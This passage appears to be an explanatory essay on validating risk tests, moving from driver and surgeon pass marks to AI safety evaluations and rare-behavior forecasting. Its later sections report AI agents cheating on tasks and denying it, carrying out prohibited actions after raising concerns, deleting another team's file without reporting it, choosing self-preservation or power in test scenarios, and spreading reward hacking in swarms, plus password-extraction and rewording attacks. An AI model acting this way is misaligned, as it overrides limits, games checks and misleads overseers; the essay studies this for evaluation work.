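Both counts are divided by the number of people tested. If H is 9, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0, the same as giving no one a biopsy, so the test is worth using even though it misses most cancers. If H is 19, the test's net benefit is 0.035, but giving everyone a biopsy is better, with a net benefit of 0.053.

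For a test with many possible scores, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a formula for the best cutoff. In terms of H, it is:

S = (1 − P) / P × 1 / H

The pass mark should be the score that is S times as common among people who will fail as among people who won't. If H is 100 and the base rate is 1 in 1,000, S is about 10, so the authority should reject only people whose scores are at least ten times as typical of dangerous drivers as of safe ones. With the same H and a base rate of 3 percent, S is only 0.32, so the pass mark should be lower when failures are rarer.

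This formula applies to candidates at the pass mark, whose risk is lower than the average for everyone below it. Swets and colleagues describe a strict cutoff for mammograms that detects 80 percent of cancers and flags 20 percent of healthy women, and a lenient one that detects 95 percent and flags 50 percent. If one woman in 100 has cancer, the strict cutoff flags about 25 healthy women for each cancer and the lenient one about 52. But among the women whom only the lenient cutoff flags, 198 are healthy for each one with cancer. An authority that looked only at the average could set its pass mark much too high.

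The harm done by a wrong rejection also depends on whether someone else takes the place. When a medical school rejects an applicant, it admits another, so the public still gets a doctor. On the partly simulated figures, replacing lowest-band applicants with applicants from the second-highest band would prevent one disciplinary case per 18 replacements. On the figures for actual students, preventing one case would take about 35 replacements. That may be a good exchange for patients, but each rejected applicant could lose a career. The formula can't determine whose losses should count, a difficulty that Vrieze also raises.

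### Training, restricted duties or a second test

Instead of refusing licenses, an authority could take the milder step of sending all 5,085 people who fail the assessment to a course. If the course prevents a fifth of the accidents they would have caused, it prevents 18, or one for about every 283 people who take it. Refusing licenses prevents 90, with about 56 people wrongly refused for each accident prevented. If one wrong refusal is as bad as making 50 people take the course, the course does about a tenth as much harm per accident prevented. But 72 accidents still happen that refusals would have prevented, so the course is the better choice only if preventing them doesn't justify the extra harm of refusing licenses.

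Sahota, Tiffin and colleagues (2025), in *Situational judgment testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training*, argue for using these tests during training rather than for admission. Among 705 Nottingham medical students, those who scored higher on a test taken in the second year had lower odds of a lapse in professionalism (odds ratio 0.64). Scores on the admissions test had no significant association with lapses (odds ratio 0.85), but the P value of 0.34 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.61 to 1.19, which includes the 0.80 from the national study. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the admissions test works less well. A better reason to use the tests during training is that a student flagged by mistake would spend a few hours in teaching rather than lose a place at medical school.

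Restricted duties fall between training and refusal. A hospital could let a low-scoring surgeon operate only under supervision, then lift the restriction after a period of good work. The hospital would also see how the surgeon performs, which it could not do if it rejected them. That evidence is hard to interpret, because supervision may prevent the mistakes the test predicted. Queensland's restrictions on drivers who failed its hazard test complicated its crash comparison in the same way.

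A second test can greatly reduce the number of wrong refusals. Suppose the 5,085 people who failed the first test take another that, as in Vrieze's example, catches 70 percent of dangerous candidates and clears 95 percent of safe ones. It fails 63 of the 90 dangerous candidates and about 250 of the 4,995 safe ones. One in five people who fail both tests is dangerous, compared with one in 56 who fail the first.

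The second test also clears 27 dangerous people who failed the first test. It saves 4,745 safe people from being wrongly refused, or about 176 for each dangerous person it clears. If an accident is more than 176 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the authority should refuse everyone who fails the first test.

These figures assume that the tests make independent errors, which Vrieze warns is rare. If both tests use video clips, a safe driver who finds clips confusing may fail both. An on-road assessment would probably be a better second test than another set of clips. The authority could also follow a suggestion by Swets and colleagues by setting several cutoffs with graded actions, such as refusal for the highest-risk candidates and training for the next group.

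### Setting the mark without outcomes: the Angoff method

The cost-weighted rule requires an estimate of the risk at each score, which few authorities have. Examining boards often ask experts to set the mark instead. A common procedure is the Angoff method, which the American psychometrician William Angoff outlined in 1971. It usually works as follows:

1. A panel agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass.
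2. Each judge estimates, for every question, the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly.
3. The sum of a judge's probabilities is that judge's pass mark, and the average across judges becomes the pass mark for the test.

If a judge estimates that a borderline candidate's chances of answering three questions correctly are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, that judge expects the candidate to get 2 of them right. On a 50-question test, an average estimate of 0.62 gives a pass mark of 31. Panels often look at how real candidates performed and then revise their estimates.

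Small changes in the judges' estimates can affect many people. Suppose scores on the 50-question test follow a normal curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 6. If the judges' average estimate is 0.62, the pass mark is 31 and 6.7 percent of candidates fail. If the estimate is 0.66, the pass mark is 33 and 12.2 percent fail. Among 100,000 candidates, that increase of 0.04 would mean about 5,500 more failures.

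The judges could all be wrong about who counts as borderline, just as the experts behind an answer key could all share a mistake. A flight instructor has seen many students barely pass a course, but can't know which pilots are barely safe enough to fly. The method also doesn't account for the base rate or how serious each kind of error is. An Angoff mark can therefore be a reasonable standard of knowledge without being a good way to prevent accidents.

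To check the mark, an authority can roughly estimate how many dangerous and safe people would fail, then calculate the H at which refusing everyone who fails becomes worthwhile. In the driving example, that H is 56, so an authority that considers an accident only 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal should lower the mark or use failure as a reason for training.

### What coaching does to the mark

Candidates start preparing for a test once it determines who gets a license or a place. If a pass mark fails 10 percent of candidates and coaching raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation, the same mark fails only 3.7 percent. The authority could offset this by raising the mark by the same amount, but if only half the candidates get coaching, no single mark treats both halves alike. At the original mark, uncoached candidates are 2.7 times as likely to fail as coached candidates with the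 same judgment.

Researchers disagree about how vulnerable situational judgment tests are to faking and coaching. Webster and colleagues regard them as tests of knowledge that candidates can't fake, since a candidate either knows what someone should do or doesn't. They add that such knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for acting well. Their argument addresses faking better than coaching, because a coach can teach the right answer without changing what a person does under pressure.

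The FAA's test for private pilots would be especially easy to coach, because the keyed answer is usually the least risky response. A coach could tell pilots to always choose the response that looks safest. Pilots who did this, and who identified the least risky response as well as the experts did, would score at least 42 out of 51, far above the average in the study.

Coaching also limits how well early results from a test apply to later applicants. In 2013, only two of the 37 UK medical schools used the situational judgment test in selection, and they gave it little weight. Applicants therefore had less reason to prepare for it than they do now. Tiffin and colleagues call for studies of later applicants because coaching and familiarity could change how the test performs.

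Some of the gain in scores after practice may still reflect better judgment that carries over to the road. To find out, an authority could include in each test some new kinds of scenario that the published practice material leaves out. If coached candidates improve on familiar scenarios but not on new ones, they have probably learned the test. If they improve on both, the authority could compare how often coached and uncoached drivers with the same score brake heavily. More heavy braking among the coached drivers would suggest that coaching had raised their scores more than their skill.

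## Calculating what a clean AI evaluation shows

People who test AI models can collect trials much more easily than people who assess surgeons or drivers. A colon surgeon may do 55 operations in three years, but a laboratory can run an AI agent through a task thousands of times in a week. AI testers usually have more difficulty interpreting a clean result, in which they never observed the harmful behavior. The zero-event bound of 3/n holds only if the n runs are independent, and runs of similar scenarios usually aren't.

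### Repeated runs and independent runs

Suppose testers write 40 versions of the disk-space job, in which the largest folder holds the only copy of some customer records, and run the agent 25 times on each. They have 1,000 runs, but if the agent does much the same thing every time it sees a given version, they have learned little more than 40 runs would have shown. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

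effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same cluster. The 1,000 runs are worth about 294 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and 77 if ρ is 0.5. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends that laboratories report this figure, but notes that it is only a rough guide when outcomes are rare. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group.

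Kaur's example is a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 test prompts (the text a user sends to the model). The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five such responses, the rate per response was between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. The report didn't give this rate, which is the one that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

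Repeating the same prompt is still worthwhile, because one response may not reveal a small risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

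Changing the wording can matter even more. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully, so a million runs would probably have produced no harmful answers. They tried 25 rewordings with roughly the same meaning, and the worst raised the chance to 28 percent.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers who build safety-critical software faced this problem before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing alone can't establish a failure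 rate that low.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. AI agents partly fit this exception. A large laboratory can run thousands of copies of an agent, and testers can present a dangerous opportunity in every run even if the agent would meet one only once a month in real use. The opportunity must be realistic, however, which Butler and Finelli took for granted in their calculation.

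Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no other information should believe after a period without failures. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. An assessor would need to have already seen a billion hours of safe operation to give even odds of a billion more.

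A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a laboratory whose last ten models all proved safe would have a 1 in 12 chance of producing an unsafe one next. Even this estimate assumes that the new model is like the old ones, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

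In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective in the newsletter *Safety Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. They thought this had made doubts about the test equipment and the scoring more important. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the other evidence available.

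### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Robu and colleagues replied in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that this calculation ignores what the assessor knew before the cars went on the road.

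In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief that the evidence can justify, such as 90 percent confidence that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. To raise confidence from 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) to 95 percent (19 to 1), the road test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence (1 to 9) must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

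The saving therefore depends on whether the assessor has good grounds for the 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. A comparable safeguard for an AI agent might be an access control that prevents it from deleting the only copy of a file. The agent's own judgment is much harder to verify in advance. *Conservative* also has a technical meaning in this work. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the pessimistic assumptions are the least favorable reading of the evidence, not what the assessor actually believes.

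*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that test runs are independent, and shows that a long clean record can reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor is 75 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The assessor also thinks there is a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) that the system is unsafe and the tests are so alike that if the first is clean, the rest will be too. On the pessimistic assumptions, confidence in the claim rises to about 84 percent after 30,000 clean tests, then falls to 73 percent after 100,000.

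Confidence falls because even a system that fails once in 100,000 uses has only a 37 percent chance of passing 100,000 independent tests in a row. The likelier explanation for a perfect record of that length is that the cases were too easy or the scoring missed the failures. Confidence would not fall this way if the system might have no faults at all, as a very simple program might, but nobody can reasonably assume that of a large AI model.

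### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Kaur's analysis applies the same reasoning about odds to AI evaluations. Let p₁ be the rate of harmful responses from a model with elevated risk and p₀ the rate from an acceptable one. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds that the model has elevated risk by:

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p₁ is 1 percent and p₀ is 0.5 percent, a clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 0.07, which is strong evidence against it. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is almost no evidence. The table gives the probability of elevated risk after a clean result, for a tester who began at 50 percent.

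| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | After 520 clean prompts | After 100,000 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 6.8% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 43.5% | Almost zero |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 49.9% | 37.8% |

How much evidence a tester needs depends on how bad each of the two errors would be, as it does when an authority sets a pass mark. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. By Kaur's figures, the regulator needs 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1 percent, and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent.

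With 100,000 trials, a clean result can't even halve the odds of elevated risk if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This comes from setting the likelihood ratio to one half. If r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one, then for small rates:

p₁ ≈ ln 2 / (n(1 − r)) = 0.693 / (100,000 × 0.5)

Kaur calls it impossible to certify safety this way below the boundary, but the boundary depends on the number of trials. A million independent trials would lower it to 1.4 in a million. The boundary also depends on r, the ratio of the acceptable rate of harm to the elevated rate, which Kaur sets at 0.5. If an acceptable model almost never caused the harm, the boundary would be half as high, and if the acceptable rate were 90 percent of the elevated one, it would be five times as high.

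The calculation also assumes that the trials are close to independent, that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and that the scoring rule stays the same. A stricter rule that also counts borderline responses would raise both rates and make a clean result more informative. But borderline responses would then be a surrogate outcome, and testers would have to check whether they predict serious harm.

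A single harmful response can be evidence that a model is safer, depending on which rates are being compared. Among 520 prompts, a model with a 1 percent rate would give about five harmful responses, and a model with a 0.5 percent rate would give two or three. Exactly one harmful response is therefore almost 7 times as likely from the safer model. If the rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, one harmful response is about 1.5 times as likely from the riskier model. One reproducible case is enough to show that a model can produce the harmful output at all, however many other runs were clean.

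### Sharper tests instead of larger ones

A test needs far fewer runs if it sharply separates safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled attempt to provoke harm succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). With ordinary prompts that produce harm 0.1 percent of the time in unsafe models and 0.05 percent in safe ones, it would take about 4,400 clean responses to lower the odds as much.

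A high success rate does not by itself make a failed attack strong evidence of safety. If an attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, a failure reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. Five such failures in a row are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the sharper test. If the attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, a failure gives no evidence about which kind the tester has. Evaluators who report only how often their attacks succeed leave out how that rate differs between safe and unsafe models, which readers need to interpret a clean result.

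These percentages are invented, and real ones are difficult to get. To estimate them, testers need one model that they know will cause the harm and another that they have good reason to consider safe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such unsafe models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Testing both models is a known-groups comparison and has the same weakness, since a test may catch a model that someone deliberately made unsafe but miss one that became unsafe in another way.

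Testers must also count each independent attempt as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has made one attempt. Counting every prompt as a trial would make the evidence look about a hundred times as strong as it is. A second independent attempt means starting again, preferably with a different expert.

### Forecasting rare behaviors from near misses

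A clean result treats every run without harm alike, even if some came much closer to harm than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used that extra information. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Their method is related to the extreme value methods that traffic researchers use to estimate collisions from near-collisions, and it has four steps:

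1. Collect a sample of prompts and estimate, for each one, the probability that the model responds with the harmful behavior. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
2. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
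4. Extend the line to forecast the highest score among a much larger number of prompts.

When each probability is written as 10 to the power −x, the line implies that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the highest probability's x by the same factor. If the tenth-highest probability among 1,000 prompts is 1 in 100,000 (x = 5) and the highest is 1 in 1,000 (x = 3), that factor is 3/5, or 0.6. The forecast for the highest probability is then 1.6 percent (x = 1.8) among 10,000 prompts and 8 percent (x = 1.08) among 100,000. A test that sampled one response to each of the original 1,000 prompts would very probably have been clean.

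The forecast is sensitive to a few prompts. If the highest probability among the 1,000 prompts had been 1 in 316 (x = 2.5) instead of 1 in 1,000, the line through the same two points would give 24 percent for 100,000 prompts. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to refuse. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more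 than a factor of ten, although mostly where both the forecast and the true value were tiny. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

Most of this work defined "harmful behavior" as producing one fixed sentence of instructions, because a computer can calculate the probability of that sentence without sampling any responses. This is a proxy, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller check with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

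They also tested choices closer to judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different standing instructions about its role. In each question, one option was to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when none of the tested instructions had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most needed. As with the FAA's test for pilots, the action chosen on paper can differ from the action taken in practice.

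Measuring the elicitation probabilities by sampling takes many samples, and later researchers have found more efficient methods. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that doesn't require this access, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another source of precise probabilities for the forecasts.

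### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same source, and left for later work the question of what happens when the two differ. They suggest using past requests from real users as test prompts, which is sensible for ordinary use. But attackers change their methods, and people find new uses for a model as it improves.

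*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines how these forecasts go wrong. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that makes the model very likely to cause harm. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. The line describes only the common kinds of prompt, so the forecast can be far too low even when the test prompts are a fair random sample. The error grows if the test prompts also differ in kind from the deployment prompts. In a game where users try to make a model reveal a password, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types. The average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled.

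Forecasts also failed on prompts from real people. Schwarzer and Niekum used messages that a public collection of chatbot conversations had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that any of them would make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues' forecasts had more often been too high than too low, but this result means a developer can't assume that the method errs on the safe side. Schwarzer and Niekum did test fairly small models, and an offensive word is a mild harm.

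Angell and colleagues had better results predicting the worst risk among unseen prompts, but their check was easier. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly put 30 percent of the prompts in the test set. Nearly every request in the larger set therefore also had a rewording in the test set, so the check shows little about entirely new kinds of request.

Kaur points out that a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use unless we assume some link between test prompts and real ones. In Kaur's comparison, prompts in two public test sets resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user requests. But those requests were ordinary, and the test sets may be closer to what real attackers send.

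Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and also made the model much less likely to reveal the password. The training needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When they trained a model without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. They advise checking a trained model with measurements not used in its training.

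## Checking what AI agent safety tests measure

Testers can run an AI agent many times, but they can't let it cause a catastrophe to find out whether it would. Every AI safety test score is therefore a proxy, and someone who validates tests of people would ask what connects the score to the harm. The strength of that connection depends on the kind of test.

### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest test to run describes a dilemma and asks a language model to choose. TrustLLM, a widely cited set of questions, casts the model as a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose it to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to what an agent will do. An agent's language model works inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, stores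 its memories and turns its text into actions. Anyone who infers an agent's safety from a questionnaire assumes that the model's answers predict its behavior inside a scaffold, and that its behavior in one situation predicts its behavior in others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly dispute the first assumption.

In one example, a model answers a questionnaire that describes a situation in which its company will replace it tomorrow and it could secretly copy itself to avoid this. The question is whether it will. An agent working at the same company would instead receive a stream of office messages, including lunch plans, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email announcing a new version of the model. Nobody tells the agent that the email concerns its own replacement or that it could copy itself. It would have to work out both, then take a series of small steps that might each look harmless.

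The difference is especially important for a test of judgment because judgment begins with noticing the danger. A questionnaire that describes the danger tests only what the model decides once it knows about it. A hazard perception test would have the same fault if it put a caption under each developing hazard.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite evidence that models' answers differ from their conduct. Models often change their answers when testers reword a question without changing its meaning, and a measure that unstable can't be very valid. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry out the same requests when acting as agents. In one experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

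Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support the same conclusion. AISI gave five leading models hacking exercises with rules about what they could do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. A questionnaire would probably have recorded the model's concerns but not its actions.

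This evidence shows that agents often behave worse than the models' answers suggest, but the answers may still be informative. People also fail to do what they say they would, yet medical situational judgment tests correlate about .32 with later measures of performance. If the models with the best answers also tended to be the best-behaved agents, a questionnaire could help to rank them. To find out, researchers would need to give many models both a questionnaire and a test of how they behave as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, but they put the burden of proof on people who use questionnaires to judge agents, which seems right when the stakes are high. They accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat, where the model's answer is the behavior being assessed.

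They also recommend trying any test of conduct on models with a known fault. If the test flags such models often enough, in varied situations and scaffolds, it must be detecting something. This standard is easy to meet, however, since a test that flagged 30 percent of the faulty models and 10 percent of sound ones would meet it. The check also doesn't cover a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

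### Refusal rates and chains of proxies

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and the score is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and criticized what it calls a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. The designer uses a set of prompts to represent a broad idea such as safety, then uses a number to represent the model's replies. Each step can lose part of what matters, as when a military training grade omits the handling of equipment.

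Yu and colleagues classified 81 percent of the 210 benchmarks as testing only for known risks with preset triggers. They found that 68 percent tested one prompt and one reply at a time, and 79 percent relied mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative, but the pattern is too strong for small coding errors to explain. A pass-or-fail rate is especially unsuitable for catastrophic harm, because an insult and working instructions for a weapon each count as one failure.

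To bring a score closer to real exposure, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below gives the formula's results for their data.

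| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,010 |

The figures printed in the review, about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, don't follow from the formula. The corrected figures support its argument more strongly. The model fails about 7 times as often on requests for sexual content as on requests about self-harm, but in real use it would let through over 800 times as many.

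The adjustment assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, and that every unrefused request does harm. It works worst for the rarest dangers. Requests for help with a biological weapon may make up one query in a billion, too few for a sample of ordinary conversations to give a usable estimate of their prevalence. The calculation also undermines another of the review's suggestions, to treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in use, because a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests will usually have a far higher failure rate per query than ordinary use does.

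Another example in the review estimates a financial loss from a benchmark score. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6 percent of a benchmark's copyright tests. Yu and colleagues multiply this rate by the estimated share of queries that try to provoke such a failure (1 percent), the share of failures that lead to legal action (0.2 percent), 3.6 million queries a year, and an average award of about $31,600. This gives an expected loss of roughly $14,000 a year. Only the first of the five factors comes from the benchmark. If 2 percent of failures led to legal action, the expected loss would be ten times as large with the same benchmark score. For catastrophic harm, there are no court records from which to estimate the later factors.

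### Cheating as a surrogate outcome

A test that gives an agent a real opportunity to misbehave avoids the main weakness of questionnaires. Since the feared harm is too rare to count or too dangerous to allow, testers count lesser misconduct instead. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring system without properly doing the job. Gray Swan classes this test under loss of control, one of its four categories of catastrophic risk, and so treats cheating on ordinary tasks as a surrogate for a much worse harm.

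*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheat that closely resembles the disk-space job. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

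Chance can't explain a gap between 4 and 63 percent, but the smaller differences are less certain. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The score is also an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, the same as an agent that cheated 4 percent of the time in every scenario. A validator would want the results for each scenario as well as the average, to tell a specific fault that the developer could look for from unreliability everywhere.

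Gray Swan's rate also combines kinds of misconduct that aren't equally close to the feared harm. According to Faisal, they include tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. An agent that seriously escaped human control would probably have to use access that nobody gave it, so crossing a boundary is roughly like a refinery leak that could lead to an explosion. Tampering with the scorer may be more like a worker's sprained ankle. Counting boundary crossings separately would probably give a better surrogate, although the count would include fewer events.

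Nobody has published evidence that links cheating rates to catastrophic conduct. Such evidence would have to show that models with higher rates cause more severe harm in use, and there are too few severe cases to compare. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, assumes that a link exists. This assumption is plausible, and experiments give it some support.

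The most direct study is *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, which describes a set of 8,993 tasks that vary in how much harm a cheat would do. After the researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where the harm was minor, it also cheated much more on tasks where the harm was serious. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. Both results suggest that minor and serious cheating share a cause. But the serious harms in the first study were simulated too, and even if training a model to cheat makes it cheat more, training it to be honest might not make it cheat less in the cases that matter.

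A developer can reduce a surrogate without reducing the harm, as the heart drugs did when they suppressed extra beats. There are signs of this with Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a different cheating benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 still seemed to lie, exaggerate its results and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. These findings are tentative and come from a few days' work posted on the forum LessWrong. They also differ from Gray Swan's, in which the two models tied, although Gray Swan's interval is wide enough to allow for a real difference.

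Even an accurate rate may not hold in other conditions. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A company that planned to use a large team of agents would learn little about their conduct by testing them one at a time.

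The ratio of minor misconduct to serious harm may also change as models improve. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage. Heinrich's ratio of minor to major injuries failed similarly because it varied between industries.

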